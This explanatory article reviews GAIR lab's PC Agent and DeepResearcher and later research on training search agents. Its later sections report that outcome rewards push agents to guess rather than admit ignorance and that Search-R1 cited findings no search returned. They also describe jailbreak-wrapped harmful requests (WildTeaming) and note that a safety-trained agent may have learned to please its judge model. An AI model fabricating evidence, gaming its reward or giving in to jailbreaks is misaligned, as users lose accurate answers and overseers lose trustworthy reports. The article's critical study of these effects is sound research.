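# Agent research at Shanghai Jiao Tong's GAIR lab: PC Agent, DeepResearcher and computer use

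## PC Agent, December 2024: learning computer work from recorded people

The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) is an academic group in Shanghai led by Pengfei Liu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. GAIR describes itself as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII) and a joint effort with Shanghai Jiao Tong. Several of its projects since late 2024 are about agents.

In this field, an agent is a language model that sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software, traditionally by reading a screenshot, sending a click or a keystroke, and reading the next screenshot. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including what was on the screen and what the agent or person did at each step.

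There are two main ways to train a model to do computer work. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce recorded examples of someone doing the task well, which people have to produce. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts and adjusts it towards those that score well. This can work without demonstrations, but it needs a way to score each attempt, and there is no obvious way to score a slide deck automatically. GAIR used supervised fine-tuning for PC Agent, released on 24 December 2024, and reinforcement learning for DeepResearcher, which followed in April 2025.

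Yanheng He, Jiahe Jin, Shijie Xia and colleagues (2024) noted in *PC Agent*, the paper that introduced the system, that even Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most advanced computer-use agents, was significantly worse than humans at operating a computer. Recordings of people working on computers were also scarce compared with the text and images that other models learn from. The shortage continued, and in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2026) still call good trajectory data a long-standing bottleneck.

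### From "tasks" to "work"

PC Agent distinguishes "tasks" from "work". Searching the web or copying a file is a task, while making a presentation or editing a video is work, because it involves several applications, decisions along the way and some taste. He and colleagues see two obstacles to moving agents from tasks to work. The first is grounding, or finding the exact screen position of the item to click. The second, which they think matters more, is that agents lack the small practical knowledge people have about using software, such as having to click the title box in PowerPoint before typing a title. Agents in 2024 could plan a presentation sensibly but then get details like this wrong.

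A recording of people's clicks leaves out the thinking they do between clicks. PC Agent proposes to remedy this by reconstructing that thinking and training the model on thoughts and actions together, an approach it calls human cognition transfer.

This is a stronger claim than that agents need more demonstrations. An ordinary recording already shows that the click on the title box comes before the typing, and a model could learn that order from the actions alone. The thesis about cognition is right only if the added thoughts contribute something the actions do not.

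### Recording the screen and the hands

The pipeline begins with PC Tracker, a recorder that runs in the background on a Windows computer. It takes screenshots continuously and keeps only the latest one in memory. When the person clicks or types, it saves the action with that screenshot, which is about 0.1 seconds old. It deliberately uses a screenshot from before the action, to capture what the person saw when deciding what to do. A screenshot from a moment later may already show the menu that the click opened.

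Raw keyboard and mouse signals are too fragmented to teach a model much. In one example from *PC Agent*, a person types "Hello" with a slip and a correction, producing nine signals that PC Tracker merges into one typing action. It also merges the signals for double clicks, scrolling and keyboard shortcuts, so that every recording consists of a dozen kinds of action. For each click, it also uses Windows to look up the name and outline of the item under the cursor. Recording every item on the screen would give more context, but it would take tens of seconds to minutes, and the user would have to wait after every action.

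A clean-up step then removes broken recordings, clicks on the recorder's own buttons, repeated pauses and clicks that served no purpose. This makes the data easier to learn from, and He and colleagues found that leaving them in also disrupted the next stage. However, the clean-up also removes some of the mistakes that people make and correct in ordinary computer use.

### Thoughts written with hindsight

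A click is stored as a pair of coordinates, such as (717, 387), which don't identify what was clicked without the screenshot. The next stage gives GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, the screenshot with the click marked in red and asks it to describe the target. In the paper's example, the coordinates become "the search box at the top center of the TripAdvisor page". A second prompt asks GPT-4o to check the description against the screenshot and correct it if necessary. The names that Windows supplies for on-screen items are not enough on their own, because many are missing or wrong, and many items in the Chrome browser are labelled only "Chrome".

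In the next step, thought completion, GPT-4o writes the reasoning the person might have had before each action. Its input is the task description, up to 50 earlier steps with their completed thoughts, the marked screenshot, and the actions the person took afterwards. For the click on TripAdvisor, it produces a thought about widening a search for well-rated restaurants near the Eiffel Tower. GAIR calls a recording with these thoughts added a "cognitive trajectory".

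Giving GPT-4o the later actions is questionable because the person at the keyboard had not yet taken them. There is a good reason to include them, though. If somebody opens a menu, closes it and opens another, only the later actions show that the first click was a search for an option, and the prompt instructs GPT-4o to consider whether an odd-looking action was exploration. But the prompt also requires GPT-4o to hide its use of hindsight. The text must sound confident about the motive, without phrases like "it seems", and must not name the next action. The result reads like a thought from the moment itself, but it is an explanation GPT-4o wrote after seeing what the person did next.

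He and colleagues acknowledge that current technology cannot record what goes on in the brain, so they offer the results as "effective approximations of genuine human cognitive activities". It is fair to call them approximations, but the paper has no direct evidence that they are effective, because nobody asked the people at the keyboard what they had been thinking and compared their answers with GPT-4o's.

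The training data also combines actions recorded from people with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Training on it is therefore partly distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. He and colleagues say that they built PC Agent entirely on open-source models, which is true of the agent when it runs but not of its training data.

### One model to plan, another to click

The finished agent has two models. The planner is Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba that reads text and images, and He and colleagues fine-tuned it on the cognitive trajectories. Each training example contains the task, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the current screenshot without red marks. The planner learns to answer with a thought and then an action. If the action is a click, it only describes the target in words.

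Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, then tries to find that target by proposing a point on the screen. The program looks up which item lies there, marks it on the screenshot and returns the picture to Molmo, which checks whether the item matches the planner's description. The reference code (He, 2024) allows three tries per click. If all three fail, or if Molmo finds no such item, the planner receives a message that its target is not on the screen and has to plan again. In one case from the paper, the planner tried to click an "Images" button that did not exist, and chose something else after receiving this message.

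For this arrangement, He and colleagues claim "near-human perfection" but give no accuracy figure. The check tests only whether a click will land on the intended item, not whether clicking that item is a good idea.

The code gives the planner a record of only its last ten steps, which matters on long jobs. When it chooses the fortieth action, it has no record of the first twenty-nine beyond what remains on the screen or in its more recent thoughts. Its instructions also give it "full permission" to do anything on the user's computer, but none of its available actions lets it ask the user a question. It can only continue, report that the job is finished or report that it has failed.

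### What the experiments found

The training set held only 133 trajectories, with about 5,400 recorded events in total. Of these trajectories, 58 were fairly simple ones in Chrome and PowerPoint, averaging 29 events each. In the other 75, which averaged 50 events, people made a presentation from a brief. Fine-tuning took about two hours on 32 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

People then judged the results. He and colleagues report that the agent carried out sequences of up to 50 steps, in which it moved between Chrome and PowerPoint, found pictures, built useful presentations of several pages, saved them and closed the programs. They do not say how many presentations the agent attempted, how many people judged them or on what scale.

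One of the briefs is for a presentation on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The brief specifies the title of every slide, the full text, which picture to search for and where to paste it. It includes the wording of a closing slide that warns readers to double-check the contents. The agent still had to carry out a long series of operations in two programs, which was hard for an agent in 2024, but whoever wrote the brief had already made the decisions about content that were supposed to distinguish work from tasks. With shorter instructions, the agent did worse and tended towards quick, superficial solutions.

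The only success rate in the paper comes from a different test. The agent had to fill in a PowerPoint template with an introduction to a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. The task took about 20 correct steps, including a search for a picture. The agent met the requirements in 11 of 20 attempts. Some of the other nine also produced a poster, but it differed slightly from what the user wanted. The project page of He and colleagues lists the demonstration as "Make 11 posters for Turing Award Winners" and doesn't mention the nine failures.

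The paper gives three reasons for not using a standard benchmark: existing ones, such as OSWorld, a set of tasks in real computer environments, mostly test basic operations like duplicating two slides; the quality of a presentation is partly a matter of taste; and a general test would not suit an agent specialised in PowerPoint. These are decent reasons for using human judges, but not for judging only one system. The same people could have assessed posters on the same 20 laureates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or from Qwen2-VL-72B before its fine-tuning. The paper says that PC Agent "substantially" surpasses existing solutions, but it supports this with a picture of one of the agent's presentations and gives no numerical baseline.

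A more serious gap is that the PC Agent paper credits the quality of the cognitive trajectories for the agent's performance with so little data, but does not report the experiment needed to test this. That experiment would train the same model on the same 133 recordings with the thoughts removed, then give it the same posters to make. Without it, the results are equally compatible with the performance coming mostly from the thoughts or mostly from the recorded actions of people using PowerPoint. GAIR measured what human recordings contribute by themselves only with the successor system, PC Agent-E.

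### Small errors over many steps

The accuracy per step implied by a 55% success rate depends on the length of the job. This illustration assumes that every step is equally likely to go right, that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the result. If p is the chance that one step goes right, a job of 20 steps succeeds with probability p^20. Setting this equal to 0.55 gives p = 0.55^(1/20), or about 0.97, so an agent that fails at nearly half of its posters would get about 97% of its steps right. Over 50 steps, the same agent would succeed with probability 0.97^50, or about 22%.

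To finish nine out of ten 50-step jobs, the agent would need to get 99.8% of its steps right, which means cutting its error rate from about 3 in 100 steps to about 2 in 1,000.

These numbers are imprecise. With only twenty attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on posters runs from about 34% to 74%, which would put the figure for 50 steps between 7% and 47%. The 22% estimate for 50 steps also assumes that every step is equally hard, which is doubtful. It is too low if failures bunch together because some laureates are much harder than others, with few good pictures to find, and too high if long presentations contain harder steps than posters do.

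The assumption that one mistake ruins the whole attempt is close to what He and colleagues observed with PC Agent, although it looks like the most artificial of the assumptions, since people often click on the wrong thing, notice, and undo it. They write that the agent's mistakes had various causes, but that it could seldom recover from them. Molmo's check caught some bad plans in advance, but once the agent had acted on one, the attempt was often lost.

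Recovering from mistakes therefore makes the agent much more likely to finish a long job. If it still got 3% of its steps wrong but repaired half of those mistakes without taking extra steps, its chance of finishing a 50-step job would rise from 22% to about 47%.

Training on demonstrations is not an obvious way to teach error recovery. A model that copies competent people mostly sees the situations they get into, so it has fewer examples of the situations its own errors create. The recordings did contain some repairs. One of the sample thoughts in GPT-4o's prompt concerns a window that failed to close and needs a second click. But the clean-up had removed some of the useless clicks, and 133 trajectories can cover only a few of the many ways in which a presentation can go wrong. He and colleagues do not test this explanation. They say error recovery needs to improve and look to reasoning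 models like OpenAI's o1 for new approaches.

The paper also mentions that the agent had difficulty with dragging and scrolling. Dragging requires a start and an end point, and the end point is often an empty spot that the agent can find only by understanding the layout, as when resizing a rectangle. Scrolling suffered because the recorder was simplified and does not track cursor movement.

### Recording without a task

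If good recordings are the bottleneck, the recorder may matter more in the long run than the agent. All 133 trajectories came from PC Tracker's task mode, in which people either receive an assignment or describe afterwards what they did. PC Tracker also has a task-free mode, which records whatever someone is doing. According to He and colleagues, an hour of continuous use produces around 2,000 events and takes up less than a gigabyte. At that rate, PC Agent's whole training set amounts to under three hours of computer use, and one person's eight-hour day would yield about three times as much.

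Such recordings don't include the person's goal, so a person or a model has to infer it. The PC Agent paper suggests using the recordings for early training on how people generally handle software, or as examples of good behaviour for reinforcement learning, but it does not test either use.

A recorder of this kind also picks up passwords, private messages and anything else on the screen. PC Tracker therefore keeps everything on the user's own machine. It has no network connection, the user starts and stops it, and each recording comes with a readable log so that the user can inspect it and discard it if necessary. This protects people only until they hand over their files. Under the instructions in the code repository, the researchers then collect the recordings from participants and send the screenshots to OpenAI's service for thought completion.

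Meta has since tried something similar on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it told staff that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, to help build agents that do office work on their own, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

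## DeepResearcher, April 2025: learning web research by trial and reward

Unlike PC Agent, DeepResearcher learned without demonstrations. It is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and answers a question, and it practised on questions with known answers. A program can score a short answer by comparing it with the right one, which avoids the scoring problem that slide decks pose. This kind of score is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer.

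### Objections to earlier search agents

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to the two usual ways of building a search agent. In one, developers write a workflow of prompts that specify when the model should search and what it should do with the results. Zheng and colleagues consider such workflows brittle, because the agent keeps to the pattern its developers foresaw and adapts badly to new kinds of question.

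The other is reinforcement learning on a local corpus, a fixed collection of documents, often a copy of Wikipedia, that the agent searches instead of the web. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two systems from early 2025, were trained this way. They decide when to search, but their training relies on the assumption that the corpus contains every answer, and the corpus supplies text in tidy passages. On the real web, information may be missing, out of date or spread over several sites, and some sites block automated readers.

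Zheng and colleagues concluded that training on the live web is a "fundamental requirement" for robust research skills. *LiteResearcher* (2026) instead treats the live web's noise and instability as the main bottleneck and describes an agent trained on a simulated web.

### One attempt at a question

One question in the paper asks for the famous bridge in the birthplace of the composer of "Gloria in D Major". The agent has to write its reasoning before every action. Here it lists three steps (find the composer, find the birthplace, find the bridge) and covers the first two with a single search request. The search tool returns up to ten results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet. The agent concludes that the composer is Vivaldi, who was born in Venice. It then searches for bridges there and answers "Rialto Bridge", using two of the ten tool calls allowed.

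When the snippets are not enough, the agent can open pages from the search results. A separate reading agent goes through each page one segment at a time, adding anything relevant to a short-term memory and deciding whether to read on. The main agent receives only what the reading agent collected. In the final version of the paper, from November 2025, Zheng and colleagues explain that several reading agents work on different pages in parallel and that another agent merges their findings.

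This spares the main model from reading long pages full of irrelevant text. But the reading agent stops reading a page if the first segments look unproductive, so it can miss an answer in a table near the end.

### Thousands of searches at once

Each training step involves 4,096 attempts, many of which search at the same moment. Zheng and colleagues spread the requests over a cluster of 50 servers. They also had to stay within search services' rate limits (their example is 200 requests per second). At that rate, sending one query from each attempt would take about 20 seconds.

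The system retries when a page fails to load or a service returns an error. It also stores search results, for seven days in the paper's example, and reuses them when an attempt sends an identical query, which reduces the cost of Google's search service. The training environment is therefore slightly more stable than the live web, because retries hide some failures from the agent and repeated queries return the same results while they are stored.

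### How the model learns from its attempts

DeepResearcher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba about a tenth the size of PC Agent's planner. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each of 256 questions.

An attempt in the wrong format, for example with a missing tag, earns −1. Any other attempt earns its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If P is the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of words in the reference that the agent gave, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). When the reference is "Rialto Bridge", that answer earns 1, while "Accademia Bridge", a different bridge in Venice, earns 0.5 because one of its two words matches. A correct answer can also score below 1. In another of the paper's examples, the agent correctly answers "Herschell Gordon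 Lewis" but earns only about 0.67 because the reference is "Herschell Gordon Lewis was a pioneer".

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, 11 are wrong and earn 0, and 1 is malformed and earns −1. The mean reward is about 0.19 and the standard deviation is about 0.53, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.54, each wrong one −0.36 and the malformed one −2.25. GRPO adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It keeps the changes small by capping how far a single update can go and penalizing drift from a reference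 model.

If all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless search in a correct attempt becomes more likely along with the good ones. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts. The exception is the text that the tools return, which Zheng and colleagues masked out of the update because the model should learn to use web pages rather than write them.

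### Questions the model could not already answer

The 80,000 training questions came from four public datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supplied about 10,000 each, mostly answerable from a single page. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supplied about 30,000 "multi-hop" questions each, which require the agent to combine facts from several places.

To make the model learn to search, Zheng and colleagues removed questions it could already answer without searching. They asked the starting model each question ten times without tools and discarded the question if any response contained the correct answer.

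They also used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to remove questions that were subjective, potentially harmful or time-sensitive, such as who currently runs Apple. Removing time-sensitive questions makes sense for scoring because they have no stable reference answer. But these are the questions on which a live web would help most, and outdated information was one of the objections to local corpora.

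The published training curves end at about step 34. If they cover all of the training, the model practised on about 8,700 questions, roughly a ninth of the set, and made nearly 140,000 attempts.

### Results on seven datasets

Zheng and colleagues tested the agent on new questions from the four training datasets and on three others: MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA. They sampled 512 questions from each dataset except Bamboogle, which has only 125. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the percentage judged correct.

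| Dataset | DeepResearcher | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 (better version) | Best method without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 53.1 | 63.0 | 43.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.6 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 37.7 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 21.3 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 43.4 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

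DeepResearcher comes first on all seven datasets. Its largest leads, which the paper's abstract reports, are 28.9 points over prompted agents and 7.2 points over agents trained with a local corpus.

The 28.9-point gap is between DeepResearcher's 66.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and the 37.7 scored by Search-o1, a prompting method with web access and no training. DeepResearcher had trained on questions from that dataset. On the three datasets it had not trained on, it led the best untrained method by 3.9 to 19.2 points.

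The 7.2-point gap comes from Bamboogle, where DeepResearcher answered 91 of 125 questions correctly and R1-Searcher answered 82. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives the gap a standard error of √(0.728 × 0.272/125 + 0.656 × 0.344/125), or 5.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +19 points. A nine-question difference is therefore too small to establish which system is better. Both systems answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but calculating it would require the results for each question.

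The two systems also had access to different sources. R1-Searcher searched Bing, restricted to English Wikipedia, but Bamboogle includes questions whose answers are not on Wikipedia. Some of the gap may therefore come from where each agent could search rather than how it was trained.

On four of the other datasets, DeepResearcher beat the better of its two trained rivals by less than 2 points, with a standard error of about 3. Only its 5.9-point lead on TriviaQA clearly exceeds the sampling error. By F1, the measure it was trained to maximise, it scored below one version of Search-R1 on Natural Questions (39.6 against 45.4) and HotpotQA (52.8 against 55.9). Zheng and colleagues reply that Search-R1 had direct access to the relevant Wikipedia corpus, whereas their agent had to search the whole internet for answers.

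A comparison in the November version gives better evidence that the training worked. Zheng and colleagues tested the starting model with the same web tools but without any training. It scored 17.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 36.8% on Bamboogle, against 66.6% and 72.8% after training. Some of this gain must come from learning to use the tools at all, because the untrained agent did worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA than a method that answered from memory, which scored 27.3%. The improvement is still large for a small model that was given no examples of how to search.

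### Planning, checking and changing course

Zheng and colleagues describe four behaviours as emergent, meaning that they appeared without being specifically rewarded: planning, cross-checking answers, reflecting on a search that has gone wrong, and being honest about not finding an answer. As evidence, they give one example of each behaviour and curves showing that the model made more tool calls and wrote longer responses over training, especially on questions with more hops.

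The example of reflection is convincing but limited. When asked where the father of Djedefhor, an Egyptian prince, was buried, the agent got results about Denethor, the father of Boromir in *The Lord of the Rings*. It noticed the mismatch, rephrased the query, identified the father as Khufu and correctly answered with the Great Pyramid of Giza.

Planning is weaker evidence of emergence. The agent begins the bridge question with a plan, but its instructions are to "first think about the research plan or what to search next". In the cross-checking example, the agent has to say which of two filmmakers is considered a pioneer. It settles on Herschell Gordon Lewis after one search, then searches for why he is considered a pioneer. That query assumes the answer, so it is more likely to find support than to expose a mistake.

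The curves also don't show whether training produced these behaviours. Longer responses could come from planning and double-checking, but they could also come from repetition. Showing that training was responsible would require counting the behaviours in the same model before and after training, and the paper has no such count.

### Admitting ignorance

Honesty is the most important of the four for leaving a research agent unsupervised, and it has the least evidence behind it. In the paper's example, the agent has to find the oil production of the city at the mouth of the Congo River in Africa's seventh-largest country. It decides that the city is Luanda, the capital of Angola, but finds figures only for the whole country. It states in its reasoning that it will not give a number without a precise source, then answers "significant portion".

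The agent rightly declined to invent a number, but it still answered with a vague claim that it had inferred rather than found. It also chose the wrong city, Luanda, without any sign of doubt. The town at the mouth of the Congo is Soyo, about 300 kilometres farther north.

The reward does not encourage the model to admit that it hasn't found an answer. A reply like "not found" normally shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0, the same as a completely wrong answer. In the group of 16 above, a refusal would have had an advantage of −0.36, like each of the 11 wrong attempts. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores at least 0.1 on average, and more if wrong guesses sometimes overlap with the reference, as "Accademia Bridge" does. Training therefore favours a guess over a refusal whenever the guess has some chance of being right. If the trained model still admits failure, it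 more likely kept that behaviour from the starting model than learned it from the reward.

Zheng and colleagues remark that "current question-answering evaluation metrics do not yet account for" this kind of reliability. Their point is about testing, but they also used F1 as the reward, so training did not account for it either.

Later measurements of similar agents fit this argument. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. Their instructions told the agent it could reply "not enough information". It did so on 1.7% of questions, though about half of its answers to the others were wrong.

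Rewarding the agent slightly for refusing to answer made its performance worse. With a reward of 0.05 for a refusal and 1 for a correct answer, the agent refused 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. GRPO's method of calculating advantages helps explain this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the reward's size. In a group with 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal has an advantage of +3.87 however small its reward.

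Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward that depends on the question. They first estimated the chance p that the agent would answer a given question correctly, then set the reward for refusing at roughly 1 − p^0.2, with a correction if the agent refused too often or too rarely overall. Before that correction, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing once p exceeds about one in four. In an agent that had first learned from a stronger model's examples, this reward scheme raised refusals from 1.2% to 19.2% and the accuracy of the answers it gave from 55.9% to 66.2%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

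Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested trained agents on a Wikipedia index from which they had deleted the articles containing the answers. Search-R1 never said it didn't know on any of 557 questions, and it was wrong on 94% of those from Natural Questions and 97% of those from HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B, a later general-purpose model of similar size, abstained on 12–15%. When the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable, Qwen3-8B abstained on more than 90%, but Search-R1 did so on less than 1%. In 72% of the cases where it answered wrongly despite these messages, its reasoning cited a finding that no search had returned.

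These results do not prove that outcome rewards are the cause, since Search-R1 and Qwen3-8B differ in more than their search training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, two much stronger models, also abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions, although they often knew the answer from memory. But Chandradevan and colleagues also point out that Search-R1's reward gave no credit for answering "unknown".

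### Harmful requests

A reward for correct answers also doesn't account for whether the agent should help with a request at all. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) gave language models three sets of harmful requests, such as how to track someone's location without their consent, and had another model judge the responses. The third set, WildTeaming, wraps the requests in tricks meant to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepResearcher's starting model. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards, while GRPO compares attempts within a group.

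| Version of the model | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Search agent, untrained | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
| Trained for correct answers, PPO | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Trained for correct answers, GRPO | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 |
| Safety rewards added, PPO | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Safety rewards added, GRPO | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Giving the model a search tool made it more harmful even before any training. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent may start with an innocent search, such as one for court cases about kidnapping, and then repeat operational details from the documents it finds.

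They conclude that training for usefulness alone increases the danger further, but this holds only for PPO. With GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepResearcher, the trained agent was less harmful than the untrained one on all three sets, but on two of them it was still more harmful than the model without search.

To make the agent safer, Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into roughly 79,000 ordinary training questions. On the harmful requests, the agent lost points for an unsafe response, gained points for a safe one, and gained more if the safe response was also helpful. It also gained points for each safe search query and lost points for each unsafe one. Harmful responses fell by more than 90%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Without the reward for queries, the PPO agent gave harmful responses to 8.9% of the RRB requests instead of 2.2%.

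The same model provided the safety rewards in training and the scores in the test, so the agent may partly have learned to produce answers that this model rates highly. The agents also searched a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018, where dangerous material is much rarer than on the open web that DeepResearcher uses.

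## Does a research agent have to train on the live web? Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zheng and colleagues' strongest claim for DeepResearcher is that training on the live web is a "fundamental requirement". They barely softened it in the abstract of the November version, where they wrote that such training "is fundamental".

If research agents have to train on the live web, training them will be expensive. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $0.50 per 1,000 live searches. DeepResearcher made 4,096 attempts per training step with up to ten tool calls each, so a step would cost at most about $20 at that price. Newer agents search for much longer. The agent in *SearchMaster* (2026) can make 200 tool calls per attempt, which could cost about $410 per step on the live web with 4,096 attempts. SearchMaster trains on 15 million stored documents instead.

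The argument for training on the live web is that an agent learns to handle only what it meets in training, and a tidy local corpus gives it no practice with the messier real web. In *DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about earlier search agents, which researchers usually tested only on well-structured wiki sources. They built WebPuzzle, a set of 24,000 training questions and 275 test questions for research on the live web. But their complaint is partly about the questions, and researchers can also write hard questions for a stored collection.

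### The comparison DeepResearcher lacked

A direct test would train the same model twice with the same questions and rewards, once on the live web and once on a local corpus, and then compare how both versions perform when searching the live web. The April 2025 paper reports no such experiment.

Zheng and colleagues rely instead on a comparison with R1-Searcher, which trained on a local corpus and did worse than DeepResearcher on Bamboogle even when it could search online. The gap was only nine questions, and any of several differences between the systems could explain it. They differed in where they could search, but also in their training data, training recipe and tools. R1-Searcher automatically summarised the first three search results, while DeepResearcher chose which pages to open.

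Comparisons between whole systems can also favour simulated training. *SearchGym* (2026) describes an agent built on a Qwen2.5 model the same size as DeepResearcher's but trained in a simulated environment. On the real web, it beat ASearcher, an agent trained with live search, by 3.89 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, and by 17 points on xbench-DeepSearch. It also needed fewer searches per question (3.71 against 5.92). But the two agents also had different training data, so the result doesn't show that simulation is better.

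### Training two copies of one agent

Yan and colleagues came closest to the direct test. Their agent answers questions about pictures, many of them from the news, by searching for similar images and for text. They trained two copies with identical settings for one pass through the data. One searched a 2025 version of Wikipedia for text, and the other searched Google.

Across five test sets, the copy trained on Wikipedia averaged 48.83% and the copy trained on Google averaged 1.88 points higher. This small lead is uncertain, partly because one of the test sets, MMSearch, has only 171 questions. If the average counts all five sets equally and the two scores are independent, MMSearch alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.1 points. Yan and colleagues also report only one training run per copy, so they can't show how much the result varies from run to run.

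The reported 13.1-fold speedup from local training applies only to the time spent on tool calls, which fell from 6,018 to 457 seconds. The model still has to write its answers and learn from them, so the whole training run speeds up by less.

The experiment isolates text search. Live image search was too slow and expensive, so Yan and colleagues collected Google's top ten results for every picture in advance and used them in both training and testing. The "local" copy therefore also learned from material found on the real web.

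Their reward also differs from DeepResearcher's. A fifth of it depends on whether the agent chose correctly between using a tool and answering directly. Before training, the starting model tried each question eight times without tools. If it failed every time, using a tool counted as the correct choice. Otherwise, answering directly did. Yan and colleagues think local training works because this reward gives the agent some credit for a sensible search even when the corpus doesn't contain the answer.

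If they are right, the result might not apply to DeepResearcher, which had no such reward. But another of their experiments suggests that it would. They trained a version locally without this part of the reward, leaving 90% for the right answer and 10% for the right format. It used tools on almost every question, which is wasteful, but its average accuracy over the five test sets was 52.6%, against 52.8% for the full version.

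### Questions without evidence

One of Zheng and colleagues' objections to local training was that the corpus may lack the answer. This proved well founded for the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search agents use.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked whether the corpus held the documents needed to answer 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. It did not for 3,321 of them, or 37%.

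Even when the agent can't find the evidence for these questions, it can sometimes answer from memory or guess. GRPO learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails, but with Search-R1's training method, the agent got 1,697 of the 3,321 questions right at least once. It got 831 of those right on every attempt and the other 866 right on only some. GRPO does learn from those 866, and it may reward lucky guesses rather than good searches.

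Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained agents with four different algorithms. Scores on the same tests rose by 2 to 6 points. When they instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of corpus changed scores by about 1 point at most. This is good evidence that the missing documents caused the gap.

They conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. This is clearest at the upper end of the 2-to-6-point range, since the best and worst algorithms in their main comparison were 4.9 points apart with the same model. Still, many of DeepResearcher's leads over its trained rivals are about as large as that 2-to-6-point gap.

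This matters for DeepResearcher because three-quarters of its training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and on the web it could look for evidence that the 2018 corpus lacked. Some of the apparent benefit of training in a realistic environment may therefore have come from having the right documents, which researchers can add to a local corpus. Zhao and colleagues can't say how much, because they did no training on the live web, where the search fees for about 100 training runs would have been too high.

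### Simulated search engines

Researchers can also create noise on purpose. ZeroSearch (May 2025) replaces the search engine with a second language model that writes documents in response to the agent's queries. The second model makes these documents less useful as training goes on. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), the method reduced search fees by orders of magnitude without making the agent's answers worse. In SSRL, a related method, the agent produces the search results itself, and the survey reports that the skills it learns transfer well to real search.

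*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents trained with search tools of different quality. Better tools led to steadier training and higher final scores, so more noise isn't always better. An agent that received random documents soon learned to stop searching because it never helped. ZeroSearch starts with useful results and then makes them worse, which gives the agent a chance to learn that searching is worthwhile.

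A language model that imitates a search engine may also make up plausible facts about the real world, which the agent could then learn. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team avoided this by generating 1,000 fictional settings, each based on a database with hundreds of rows of invented facts. One contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brands but invented models. The agent can't answer questions about these settings from memory, so it has to search.

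The Qwen Team then compared this training with training on a live search engine, starting both from the same model. They tested both agents on WideSearch, which has 200 tasks that require collecting facts from the real web into a table. The scores measure how accurately the agents filled in the cells, and the results cover the first 60 training steps.

| | Before training | Simulated search | Live search |
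|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch score | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| Searches per attempt | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Page-reading calls per attempt | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

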